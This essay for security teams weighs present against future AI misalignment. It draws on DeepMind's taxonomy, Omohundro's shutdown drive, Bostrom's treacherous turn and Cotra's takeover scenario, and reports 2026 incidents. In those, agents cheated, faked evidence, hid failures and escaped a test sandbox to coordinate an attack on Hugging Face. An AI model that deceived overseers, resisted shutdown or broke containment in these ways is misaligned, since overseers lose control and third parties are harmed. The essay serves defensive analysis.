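# Present and future AI misalignment: how security teams should weigh the two

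## What misalignment is and which security teams face it

Misalignment means that an AI model pursues aims, or acts in ways, that its developer and operator did not intend, without an attacker causing it. The developer is the company that trained the model, and the operator is whoever runs it, usually a different organisation. A misaligned chatbot gives bad answers, which a person can ignore. But companies and governments now also let models read mail, change files and pay invoices, so a misaligned model can do damage before anybody has looked at its output. Security teams therefore have to deal with misalignment as well as hackers and dishonest staff.

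People disagree about how much attention security teams should give misalignment. One view is that the misbehaviour of today's models matters less than that of later ones, which may be able to hide from the people overseeing them or resist being switched off. That view is hard to judge when "misalignment" can mean either a mistaken file deletion or a deliberate cover-up.

### Agents and oversight

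An AI agent is a model with tools and permissions that takes many steps on its own to finish a task. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from cyber security agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, lists external tools, data sources, a memory and a planning workflow as the parts around the language model. Some agents start other agents to handle parts of the task. Permissions matter most for security because they limit what an agent can do. For example, an agent that can only read a calendar can leak little besides the calendar's contents.

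Oversight is everything people use to see, judge, correct and stop what a model does. The joint guidance recommends live monitoring, a way to interrupt a running task, and compulsory human approval for some decisions. It also recommends an audit afterwards and a way to undo what the agent did. A team can monitor an agent very well in real time and still have no working way to halt it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists interruptibility and human oversight as two separate principles for managing agents.

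### Google DeepMind's four areas of risk

Researchers at Google DeepMind sort the risks of AI largely by asking who, if anyone, means harm. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, name four areas (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches skilled people across most intellectual work):

- Misuse: a user deliberately has the model do harm that its developer did not want, such as helping with an attack on critical infrastructure.
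- Misalignment: the model knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent.
- Mistakes: the model causes harm without knowing that it will. An agent running a power grid might burn out a transmission line because it had no information that the line needed maintenance.
- Structural risks: harm grows out of the dealings of many people, organisations and AI systems, and no change to any single one of them would have prevented it.

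Structural risks need new norms or institutions, so a security team can do little about them.

Shah and colleagues say a model causes harm "knowingly" when the cause lies in the model or its training, so that someone could in principle predict the harm by examining the model, even if the model could not explain the reason. If the cause lies in surroundings the model had no information about, the harm is a mistake. Their example is a joke about death told to a user who is at a funeral. On this definition, a model that has learned to flatter its users is misaligned even if it isn't plotting anything.

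Such faults arise in training in two ways. In specification gaming, the reward favours something other than what the designers wanted, and the model learns to do that instead. In goal misgeneralisation, the training is consistent with more than one goal, and the model learns the wrong one. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, describes a well-known experiment in which an agent learned to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of an obstacle course. When the coin was moved, the agent still ran to the right-hand end.

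Other writers use the term more loosely. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, counts any departure from what developers or users intended as misalignment, even a chatbot telling someone who wants their car washed to walk to the car wash. It then lays out a spectrum from ordinary error through strategic rule-breaking to lasting hostile aims, and finds no study showing that deployed models have reached the hostile end. For a security team, separating mistakes from misalignment is more practical because the two need different fixes.

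### One log entry, four causes

Suppose a company runs an agent that writes its weekly sales reports. The agent can read the customer database and upload files. One morning the log shows that overnight the agent's account copied the whole customer table to a server outside the company. The credentials were valid and the upload tool was one the agent may use. At least four stories fit:

- Mistake: an employee asked for a backup before a migration, and the agent took the destination from an old settings file that still contained a former supplier's address.
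- Malicious user: a salesman about to join a competitor asked for the copy and dressed the request up as routine.
- Compromise, meaning that an attacker takes over or steers the model: a document the agent read for its report contained hidden instructions to send the table to that address.
- Misalignment: nobody asked for a copy. The company's system was slow, and the agent moved the data to a server where it could finish the report sooner, although its instructions forbade taking customer data outside.

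The log entry is the same in each case. The joint guidance from the five countries has a similar scenario, in which an insider asks an agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. In another scenario, an attacker works through an agent's trusted identity, and the audit trail looks legitimate. Outsiders see even less. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) points out that when a web page redirects someone's agent into stealing data, the victim sees the loss but has no evidence of whose agent it was.

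So the investigator needs other records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out which records help identify which causes. Users' requests and the outside material an agent took in show the circumstances in which the agent acted. The reasoning trace, the working that many models write out before they act, can help identify every kind of cause.

A malicious user is the easiest cause to establish, because the request is in the history under somebody's name and that person had no business reason to make it. The response is to suspend the account and start a disciplinary or criminal case, as with any dishonest employee. The agent also needs fixing, because it did something for the salesman that his own access rights would not have allowed. It should check the rights of the person asking as well as its own.

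The evidence for compromise is in what the agent read shortly before the transfer. If the agent changed course right after opening a document that contains the server's address, that is close to proof. The team should then treat the event as an intrusion by blocking the source, replacing the credentials and searching for the same text elsewhere, including the agent's own memory. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which observers mistook a poisoned shared memory for misalignment of the model, and warns that operators may then retrain a model when they should quarantine its memory. Retraining would leave the planted instruction in memory, where the next agent could read it.

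Even when a compromise is well documented, it can be unclear why the model complied. In the EchoLeak case of 2025, researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the vulnerability, but as Ezell and colleagues note, the public advisories do not establish whether the model mistook the hidden command for a genuine request or recognized it as malicious and complied anyway.

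Telling a mistake from misalignment is harder, because neither has an outside culprit to find. *Model Incrimination*, a paper on this problem, starts from the premise that bad behaviour alone does not establish misalignment. It proposes that investigators read the reasoning trace for possible explanations, then change the agent's surroundings and see which explanation predicts the result. In the database case, the team could rerun the job on dummy data with the old address corrected. If the copy now goes to the company's own backup server, the overnight transfer was a mistake. If the team plainly reminds the agent that it must not move the data out and it keeps finding ways to do so, misalignment becomes the better explanation.

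*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the same line of research, describes one such inquiry into Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model. The investigators told the model to add an automatic check to a software library, but the library already had so many errors that the check blocked the model's own work. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the check instead of fixing the errors. It did this less often when there were fewer errors to fix, as would be expected if it was avoiding effort. When asked in the third person what one should do, it never answered that the errors should stay, so it had not simply misunderstood. The investigators then let it choose how broad a review its work would get. A model hiding its cheating should choose the narrow review more often after cheating, but Kimi did not. They concluded that the laziness was real and that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment,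 though they conceded that the model might have recognised the test.

The same post collects ten cases of alarming behaviour that turned out to have a harmless explanation. In one, testers planted false, defamatory material about Anthropic in the search results given to its model Claude Opus 4.5, and the model made up other results. It had interpreted the material as an attack using hidden instructions, which it had been trained to ignore, but its response looked like deception on Anthropic's behalf.

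Given that record, it is reasonable to presume a mistake until the evidence points elsewhere. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a catalogue of incidents from public sources, instructed its automatic classifier to presume a mistake when in doubt. The paper predicts that this presumption will weaken as models get better at understanding instructions, because misunderstanding will become a less plausible explanation. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) distinguishes planned harm from mistakes by checking the reasoning trace for signs that the agent planned it. This is a sensible first step, but a trace does not always reflect what drove the behaviour.

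The company's response depends on whether the agent made a mistake or is misaligned. After a mistake, the company corrects the settings file and adds a rule that holds large transfers until a person approves them. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that such a rule is enough for a confused model, but that a model deliberately subverting its overseers will find a way round it, and the company then needs stronger and more expensive measures. If the agent is misaligned, the company also needs to cut its permissions, check what other copies of the model have been doing, and tell the developer, who may be the only one able to retrain it.

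All this assumes the records still exist. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, according to Ezell and colleagues, and some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the developer stored nothing. A company that keeps no logs of its own and finds the copied table after six weeks may never learn which explanation was true.

### Where compromise and misalignment overlap

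Google DeepMind has no separate category for compromise. Its "misuse" category concerns what the user does, but in a compromise the user may be as much a victim as the company. The CNAS paper argues that compromise and misalignment overlap because many of the same tools detect and limit both, and because a compromised model may behave much like a misaligned one. Blocking uploads to unknown servers would have stopped the database copy whatever its cause.

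CNAS also describes how they differ. Misalignment can arise from training without an adversary, leaving no attacker to track. Testing can miss it, because the wrong aim may produce the right behaviour until conditions change. It may also get worse as models improve. An upgrade helps a targeting system that misses because it is not good enough, but it makes a system that has learned to pick the wrong targets better at hitting them. Waiting for the next version is therefore a bad way to deal with misalignment, though it is reasonable for mistakes.

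### Going unnoticed and evading oversight

An agent evades oversight when it deliberately conceals its actions from overseers or interferes with their means of correcting it. Much of what agents do goes unnoticed without any evasion, because they work faster than people can follow and their logs are long and repetitive. A useful test for evasion is whether the agent acts differently when somebody is able to see or correct what it does, in ways that make its actions less likely to be seen or corrected.

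An agent might finish eleven jobs, fail at the twelfth and leave the failure out of its summary. If it omits successes just as often when space is short, it is writing poor summaries. If it omits only failures, because its training rewarded reports that looked good, the behavior is misalignment in Google DeepMind's sense, since the cause lies in the training, but it is not yet clearly evasion. The case for evasion becomes strong if the agent mentions in its reasoning trace both the failure and a reason to keep it from the reader, or if the omissions stop whenever the agent has information that someone will check the work.

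An agent that deletes a log to save disk space is a harder case, because the overseers lose their record whatever the motive. The team can test the agent in a copy of the system that has plenty of free space, or that has larger and less important files to delete. The disk-space explanation is more plausible if the agent then leaves the log alone. If it still deletes the log and doesn't report doing so, the explanation looks like a pretext. The team can prevent such deletions without knowing the motive by following the joint guidance, which already advises giving agents no write access to logs. But the motive affects how far the team can trust every other record the agent could have altered.

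### "Present" and "future" are levels of capability

The distinction between present and future misalignment depends on what a model can do, rather than on dates. Present misalignment occurs in models that cannot reliably hide from their overseers or resist correction, and future misalignment occurs in models that can. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats loss of control similarly, as requiring both certain capabilities, such as evading oversight and carrying out long-term plans, and a tendency to use them.

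A model in use today could therefore already fall on the future side, and a small model released in 2030 could fall on the present side. The side also depends on where the model is used, because a model that would never get past a developer's monitoring may easily go undetected at a firm where nobody reads the logs. Judging where today's models fall requires measurements and evidence from the 2026 incidents in which agents reached real systems.

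### Three kinds of organisation

An ordinary company buys its models or rents access to them. Its agents may have access to mailboxes, customer records, source code and sometimes payments. The company usually cannot retrain the model or inspect how it was made, so its main means of control is the permissions it grants. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. The sales-report agent goes against that advice because it can access the whole customer table.

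High-stakes users are organisations such as government agencies, armed forces and operators of critical infrastructure. CNAS describes the usual limits on models in national security work: they analyse intelligence using restricted data, make plans without authority to carry them out, and run cyber operations in closed test environments under human supervision. It also describes growing pressure to loosen these limits, because a capable model is more useful with access to more data, command systems or the open internet. Conflict is a further difficulty because it produces the unfamiliar situations in which a model's hidden wrong aim is most likely to show.

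Agents at AI developers have the most consequential access. They generate training data, write training code, shape the reward signals and help to evaluate the next model. CNAS compares their position to that of a trusted insider. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) says there is a significant chance that developers will eventually hand parts of their research to a misaligned agent with permissions like an employee's. Such an agent could sabotage the tests of its successor, and the developer would then have a more capable model, also misaligned, working on the one after that. A fault in the next model reaches every company and agency that runs it, whereas a copied customer table harms only the company that held it and the customers listed in it.

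## The argument for giving future models more weight

People who want more attention on future models often think well of present ones. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models are "pretty well aligned", and that he was still very worried about later ones. Five premises connect the two opinions:

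1. People find and correct most of the misbehaviour of present models.
2. Its harm stays bounded because they find and correct it.
3. More capable models may become able to evade oversight, and may have reason to.
4. The harm would then be larger, harder to reverse and less visible.
5. Defences take time to build, and people cannot learn all of them from failures.

By this argument, a security team should give future models more weight than a count of present incidents would suggest. The argument fails unless later models become able to evade oversight, but it can hold even if today's models are harmful and later ones aren't malicious. If defences against later models are quick to build, teams can wait to build them. If people are missing a lot of today's misbehaviour, present models deserve more attention than the argument gives them.

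### Omohundro, Bostrom and Cotra

An instrumental goal is one that helps with almost any other goal, such as staying switched on. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, argued in *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper first posted in 2007, that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have such goals. In the *AGI-08 Talk*, a March 2008 conference talk on the paper, he used the example of a robot that picks whatever actions are most likely to win it chess games. The robot can't win games once it is switched off, so it will act to stop people from switching it off, even if nobody has programmed in a fear of death. It will also try to get extra computers and energy, because they would help it play better. This argument is the origin of the worry about shutdown resistance, meaning behaviour that prevents or delays a stop order, whatever its cause.

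Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" because they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". The reasoning assumes a system that ranks outcomes consistently and picks the best. Omohundro defends this assumption by arguing that inconsistency is wasteful, since someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep travelling in circles, and that a system able to improve itself would remove such flaws. But nobody writes a ranking of outcomes into a language model, so it is unclear how closely current models fit the argument.

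The chess robot would also be easy to catch, because it resists in plain sight. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom explained why that warning might never come. In his scenario, driverless trucks and military drones make fewer mistakes as they get smarter, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer AI. Researchers then test a much more general system in a closed environment, and they let it out because it behaves very well. Bostrom called the next step the treacherous turn, in which an AI that cooperated while it was weak acts on its own aims once it is strong enough to get away with it. He argued that once an AI is smart, making it smarter makes it more dangerous.

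The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014) presents the treacherous turn as Bostrom's answer to an obvious criticism of the case for doom, that people can test a system before they trust it. If Bostrom is right, passing the test is weak evidence that a system is safe, because a patient system with other aims would also pass. The turn doesn't require a plan made in advance. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. It gives good answers and earns money for years, until it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would make the sponsor happier.

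Both arguments concern AI in the abstract. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, applied them to a training method that companies were actually using. *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) imagines a company, Magma, that trains a model, Alex, by having people rate its work on many kinds of task. The story goes like this:

- Alex becomes a good planner and learns a lot about how Magma trains it and what its raters are like.
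- The raters make systematic mistakes, so deceiving them sometimes earns a higher rating than honest work. Training therefore pushes Alex to appear safe at all times and to mislead people where that pays. Cotra calls this playing the training game.
- In the laboratory the damage is limited, because Magma can shut Alex down or go back to an older version.
- Magma then sets many copies to work on research, which soon moves too fast for people to follow. Seizing control of its own rewards now becomes Alex's best strategy, and it would be the best strategy for most other aims too.

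If people catch an early attempt and penalise it, Cotra expects Alex to become more patient and its behaviour to become harder to read. She also expects ordinary safety work to fix faults that make a product unsellable, such as making prejudiced remarks or deleting a whole codebase, but to do nothing to prevent a takeover. If she is right, present incidents would be mild, so a mild record can't count as evidence against her scenario.

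Cotra concludes that a takeover is more likely than not if companies race ahead, this kind of training keeps working at larger scales, and companies take only basic precautions against takeover. Cotra adopted the first and third of these assumptions to make the discussion clearer, without asserting that they are true.

### Present misbehaviour and what contains it

Nobody can count the misbehaviour they have missed, so it is hard to show that people catch most of it. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped a controlled test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on a test, according to Fortune's *OpenAI: Our models accidentally compromised Hugging Face* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison, in *The first known runaway AI agent* (2026), was puzzled that OpenAI had not noticed. If a leading developer can overlook such a break-in during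 its own test, a company that rarely reads its logs could overlook a great deal.

Still, people did discover the break-in. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists sceptical of AI catastrophe, reviewed that summer's incidents and judged that the agents were "incompetent at hiding their traces". This supports a modest version of the premise, that people find most serious misbehaviour, though sometimes too late to stop it. If people actually find less than that, the team will have underestimated its present problem, but it will have no less reason to worry about future models, since oversight that misses clumsy agents will miss skilled ones too.

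Detection may also have little to do with why the harm has been small. The models may have been too weak to do much damage, an explanation that the news site Transformer attributes to some researchers in *Misaligned AI is no longer just theory*. Or limits on what agents could reach may have prevented greater harm, whether or not anybody was watching. Many security practitioners take this view of the 2026 incidents, and Kapoor and Narayanan agree with them that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. Security experts interviewed in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (Hall, 2026) likewise called for tighter oversight rather than panic.

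This objection seems largely right, and the premise should credit access limits as well as detection. If harm has stayed small because models are weak, that protection disappears as they improve. Access limits last longer, but people loosen them when a model has behaved well for a while, and somebody has to notice when an agent gets around one. So detection still matters, though less directly than the premise suggests.

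### Whether later models would have reason to hide

Many researchers accept that a future model could hide things but doubt that it would. David Wheaton makes the most specific case for this doubt in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training to protect some other aim. Wheaton argues that this requires long-term goals and an awareness of its own situation, and that both are very unlikely to arise while the model is still learning only from text. But it should learn from that text what people want. If it understands the intended goal before it becomes strongly goal-directed, training can direct it towards that goal, and it never has a rival aim to protect.

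The argument works well against one route to deception, in which a model first acquires a hidden goal and then behaves well to disguise it. It is weaker against the route Cotra describes, because a model can understand what its developers want and still learn reward hacking, which means getting a good score on a task by cheating. This requires no long-term goal. A model that scores better when nobody sees the cheating has a reason to hide it, and hiding it misleads the overseer even if that reason is shallow.

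Experts disagree about how likely misalignment is to pose serious risks. Transformer mentions an informal 2021 survey of AI safety researchers in which some put the chance below 5% and others above 95%. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed instrumental goals in 2019 as something for "a fantasy world", and argued in 2023 that customers and regulators would press companies to get rid of unaligned systems. Customers and regulators do exert that pressure, but only over faults they can see.

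Singhal (2026) argues in *The Conscience Fallacy* that to call the model rogue is "to report a gap in human judgment as an act of the ...", because people produced its training data, ranked its answers, wrote its principles and drew the line that it crossed. That is a fair point about blame, and developers should not describe their own failures as a machine's rebellion. But it makes little difference to a security team with an agent on its network that conceals what it does, because the team has to detect the concealment whoever is responsible.

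### The normal-technology objection

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the best-known case against expecting disaster from later models. A normal technology can still be very important, as electricity and the internet were. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI methods to keep improving, perhaps quickly, but they expect the effects on society to take decades because organisations change slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, and they think this doesn't require a technical breakthrough.

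Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument on a distinction between capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is its ability to change its surroundings. They accept that capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but deny that power has to follow, since people decide what a system is allowed to change. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that capable systems will gain power, so they concentrate on giving those systems the right aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather withhold the power, using methods that engineers already know: minimal access rights, audits, automatic cut-outs, and reversible actions.

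The essay gives two reasons to doubt that models will evade oversight. First, a system has to prove itself before people trust it with important work. A robot that steals paperclips when told to fetch them as fast as possible will be switched off and redesigned long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory. Second, the essay calls deception "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". It argues that defenders can examine a model's internals, which a model cannot do to them, and can use several defences in sequence. Advances that make models better at deceiving also make them better at catching deception.

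The paperclip thief is a poor test case because such a system fails early. Bostrom's patient system would pass every stage of probation and gain more access at each one. An OpenAI researcher's *Personal Statement on AI Risk* of September 2026 argues that testing already faces this difficulty, because models now recognise tests so often that future experiments will reveal "almost nothing new" about how they would behave without human control. If so, engineers can no longer rely on those experiments to solve the engineering problem. But this is one insider's judgement, and measurements of what present models can hide are a better guide.

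So far, AI has helped less than one would hope in catching other AI. Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, a safety group that investigated the Hugging Face break-in with the evaluation organisation METR. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes him as finding the AI analyses available to the investigators often wrong, overconfident or lacking key details. Yet people worried about misalignment are also counting on AI oversight. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect supervision to get harder as the gap between the model and its overseer widens, and they plan to use AI to oversee sufficiently powerful systems. The disagreement is therefore over whether detection will improve faster than concealment, and nobody has shown that either outcome is inevitable.

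The normal-technology view is stronger on the size of the harm. If a misaligned agent has to get past bank controls, patched software and safety regulations, those defences limit the damage it can do, even when nobody notices it at first. The same defences work against criminals, so money spent on them isn't wasted if misaligned agents never appear. Kapoor and Narayanan add that the safety community treats escaped agents as catastrophic in themselves because it assumes that an endless list of dangers follows. They would rather name each danger and defend against it, and they consider autonomous cyberattack an urgent one at present.

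One reason to give future models more weight is that a thousand copies of a model share the same faults, while a thousand employees each have different ones. Singhal calls this common-mode failure, a term from reliability engineering. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts rapid progress, rejects both the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly and the claim that control is enough without alignment.

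The third reason is a concession Kapoor and Narayanan made in September 2026. They said their original essay had paid too little attention to risks that arise while a company is developing and testing a model, before it is in wide use. They had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how fast abilities could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity. This weakens the objection, because slow adoption by hospitals and banks offers no protection against an agent that breaks out of its developer's own test. They also maintain that part of their view held up, since the agents' behaviour became public while it was still far from causing serious harm, but this applies only to the incidents that are known.

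Some large harms would be less dramatic than a break-in. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* on an AI loss-of-control warning shot describes the most dangerous case as losing control so gradually that nobody notices until it is too late. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, distinguishes deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control, and warns that society could drift into a "state of vulnerability" in which the worst kind becomes possible. The most extreme harm is extinction, the subject of *The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, but Franzen worries more about people using AI to hurt other people. A security team doesn't need to settle that dispute, because the argument only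 requires future harm to be much larger than what the team sees now. That is plausible for AI developers and much less certain for a firm whose agents have access to very little.

### Why not wait for failures?

Security has mostly improved by learning from break-ins, so it is reasonable to ask why AI should be different. A review of "AI as Normal Technology" in the law journal Jotwell states the case against early preparation, which is that whatever people do today about superintelligence "will turn out to have been mistargeted when the time comes." Narayanan and Kapoor compare the present to the start of the Industrial Revolution, when it made sense to think about life with machines but trying to predict electricity would have been futile.

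Shah and colleagues answer that severe harms are an exception, because people cannot wait to see one before deciding how to prevent it. Preparation therefore has to start before there is clear evidence of the capabilities that would make it necessary, a problem they call an evidence dilemma. People also cannot learn from failures they don't notice, and Cotra argues that punishing a model for a failure they do notice may teach it to be more careful to avoid notice. Bostrom goes further and imagines an AI that malfunctions in a reassuring way, so that the engineers who examine it trust the next one more.

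Still, the worry about mistargeting ought to limit how far ahead people prepare. Shah and colleagues plan for the capabilities that could plausibly arise over the next several increases in scale and leave more powerful ones for later. They assume that AI abilities will grow without huge sudden jumps relative to the computing power and research that go into them, so developers can test their methods as they go. They also prefer measures that a developer can put in place quickly, in case time turns out to be short.

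Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, made a similar distinction in an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*. He said that fixing reward hacking and building better graders should help for the next few generations of models, but he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. He also gave a one-in-three chance, if nobody slows down, of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, which would leave very little time to learn from failures. In 2025 Sören Mindermann, scientific lead of the first *International AI Safety Report*, told Transformer that models would not do anything seriously dangerous on their own that year, but he made no promises about 2026.

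The sceptics accept more of this argument than their slogan suggests. *AI as Normal Technology* recommends early warning systems, compulsory incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, on the grounds that these help whatever AI turns out to be. In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan say that controlling agents is an unsolved problem and will stay possible only with enough investment now. The remaining dispute is mostly about how specific the preparations should be. An alarm that goes off when an agent touches its own logs will probably be useful in five years, but a detailed plan for containing one imagined superintelligence may well not be.

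### An illustrative calculation

The premises don't establish how much more weight future models should get, but a simple formula shows which quantities matter. The contained loss is the damage from an incident that somebody catches in time, and the uncontained loss is the damage from one that nobody catches in time.

Expected loss = attempts × [(1 − chance caught) × uncontained loss + chance caught × contained loss]

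Here, an "attempt" means any time a model starts to do something harmful that nobody intended. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| | Present models | Future models | Future models, smaller loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts in the planning period | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Chance caught | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| Uncontained loss | $2m | $100m | $5m |
| Contained loss | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
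| Expected loss | $2.95m | $100.05m | $5.05m |
| Break-even probability | – | about 3% | about 58% |

Of twenty attempts by present models, the team misses one, which costs $2m, and catches nineteen, which cost $50,000 each, for a total of $2.95m. Of two attempts by future models, it misses one, which costs $100m, and catches the other, which costs $50,000, for a total of $100.05m.

The future figure applies only if such models appear in the planning period, so the team has to multiply it by the probability that they do. The two cases have equal expected losses when that probability is about 3% ($2.95m divided by $100.05m). Above this break-even point, the future case accounts for more of the expected loss. If an uncontained future failure would cost only $5m, the break-even point rises to about 58%, and anyone who thinks such models are less likely than not to appear should worry more about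 the present.

In every column of the example, the team misses exactly one attempt on average, because the future models are harder to catch but also try less often. Nearly all of the difference therefore comes from the size of the uncontained loss rather than from how well the models hide. Catching misbehaviour still limits its harm. If the chance of catching present models fell from 95% to 50% and nothing else changed, their expected loss would rise from $2.95m to $20.5m.

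The 95% catch rate is also the least trustworthy number in the table. A team that has caught nineteen attempts can only assume that it missed one. If it actually missed nineteen, each causing $2m in damage that it blamed on something else, the present loss is $38.95m and the break-even probability rises from 3% to 39%. Undercounting missed attempts can therefore reverse the conclusion even if the team's view of the future stays the same.

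The formula treats attempts as independent events, although copies of one model may all fail on the same day. It uses averages, although a company with $30m in reserves would survive several $2m losses but not one $100m loss. It counts only losses to the organisation making the calculation, which is a serious omission for an AI developer whose faulty model goes out to thousands of customers. It also leaves out the cost of reducing each risk.

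### Can a large enough loss justify any spending?

Anyone can get any answer by changing the assumed size of the uncontained loss. At $10 billion the break-even probability drops to about 0.03%, and at a high enough figure it becomes too small to rule out. Narayanan and Kapoor object to this kind of calculation because AI catastrophe has no comparable past cases and no precise model, so estimates of its probability are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. An insurer, by contrast, can work out the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. They add that the effects of policies are just as uncertain, and that a restriction meant to reduce the risk might increase it. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is.

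They are right about the estimates, but a team that leaves a risk out of its plan is implicitly estimating that the risk is below the break-even point. A break-even figure makes the judgement easier, because the team only has to decide whether its estimate is above or below 3% or 58%, though that may still be hard. Somebody who accepts Wheaton's figure of less than 1%, and thinks hidden goals are the only route to serious evasion, would be below even the lower threshold. It is also not strange to prepare for events that may never happen. Quartz gives the examples of bank stress tests and earthquake building codes.

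Those examples also show how to limit the spending. A building code limits what owners must spend on earthquake safety by specifying the shaking a building must withstand. Similarly, a team should be able to explain how its $100m loss would happen, including which agent would cause it and what that agent could access. If the agent can reach only one customer table, the loss cannot exceed the cost of losing that table.

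A security measure is worth only the loss it prevents, so a large expected loss doesn't always justify a large budget. Suppose a new monitoring system costs $1m, would raise the chance of catching the future models from 50% to 60%, and would save about $20m if those models arrive. The team should buy it if the models have a 10% chance of arriving, which makes the system worth about $2m, but not if they have a 3% chance, which makes it worth about $600,000.

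## What misaligned behaviour has done so far

Until the summer of 2026, most evidence about misbehaving agents came from tests and from whatever developers chose to publish. Then OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute each disclosed that agents under test had acted against real organisations. These cases are the best check so far on the claim that people find and correct most of what present models do wrong, and that this limits the harm.

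### METR's catalogue

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 cases in June 2026, before the incidents of that July, in which an agent acted clearly against its user's intention. METR scores each case for overreach and deception. Its *Progress Report* (2026) defines overreach as how far the agent knowingly exceeded the limits its user had set, for example by breaking out of a closed test environment or using resources it was not meant to have. Deception covers the steps the agent took to avoid detection or hide what it had done, such as lying to the user or choosing the approach least likely to get it caught.

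Both scales have four tiers, based on how much oversight people would have needed to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within its task. Higher up, it gets past routine security or monitoring, and at the top it resists people who are actively investigating it or trying to shut it down. An AI grader then places each case within its tier.

In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent both overreached and deceived. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. But METR found no case in which an agent managed to disable a monitor or erase evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44 "if applied".

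The catalogue is not a random sample. Eighteen cases come from METR's own tests, where staff picked the most interesting of more than 100 solutions they had judged to be cheating. Companies supplied two anonymously. The other 24 come from public documents, including 21 from Anthropic's reports on its new models. Anthropic therefore accounts for nearly half the list, which probably reflects how much it publishes more than how badly its models behave. METR leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, which makes the cases less artificial. It also says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not disclose or never noticed.

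Agents cheat most when the work is hard. METR found that agents given hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to finish the job or appear to have finished it. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* cites METR's finding that agents cheated in 16% of their successful runs on the hardest tasks. One agent faked a screenshot of a web app as proof that it had built the app. Another accidentally saw the right answer, then widened the margin of error on its own estimate so that the result wouldn't look suspiciously precise.

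Yet METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power, outside artificial scenarios. This finding carries some weight because METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how those companies use them. METR thought agents using these models could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but the misbehaviour it had actually seen by June was agents cheating at their work.

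### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

From 7 July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. It intended each agent to work without access to the internet or the other agents, and it turned off some safeguards so that the test would show the models' full abilities. To pass, an agent had to retrieve a secret string from a piece of software by using one specified flaw. Many of the tasks could not be solved this way. ExploitGym's makers estimate the share at roughly 30–40%, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) counts 198 of 898 tasks that no model has ever solved.

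Agents stuck on those tasks looked for ways to cheat. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) uses about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct what happened next. About 1,200 agents found one another through a shared internal service and left more than 70,000 messages and files there. They handed out assignments, set up mailboxes and vetoed one another's plans. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the attackers ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells to the public.

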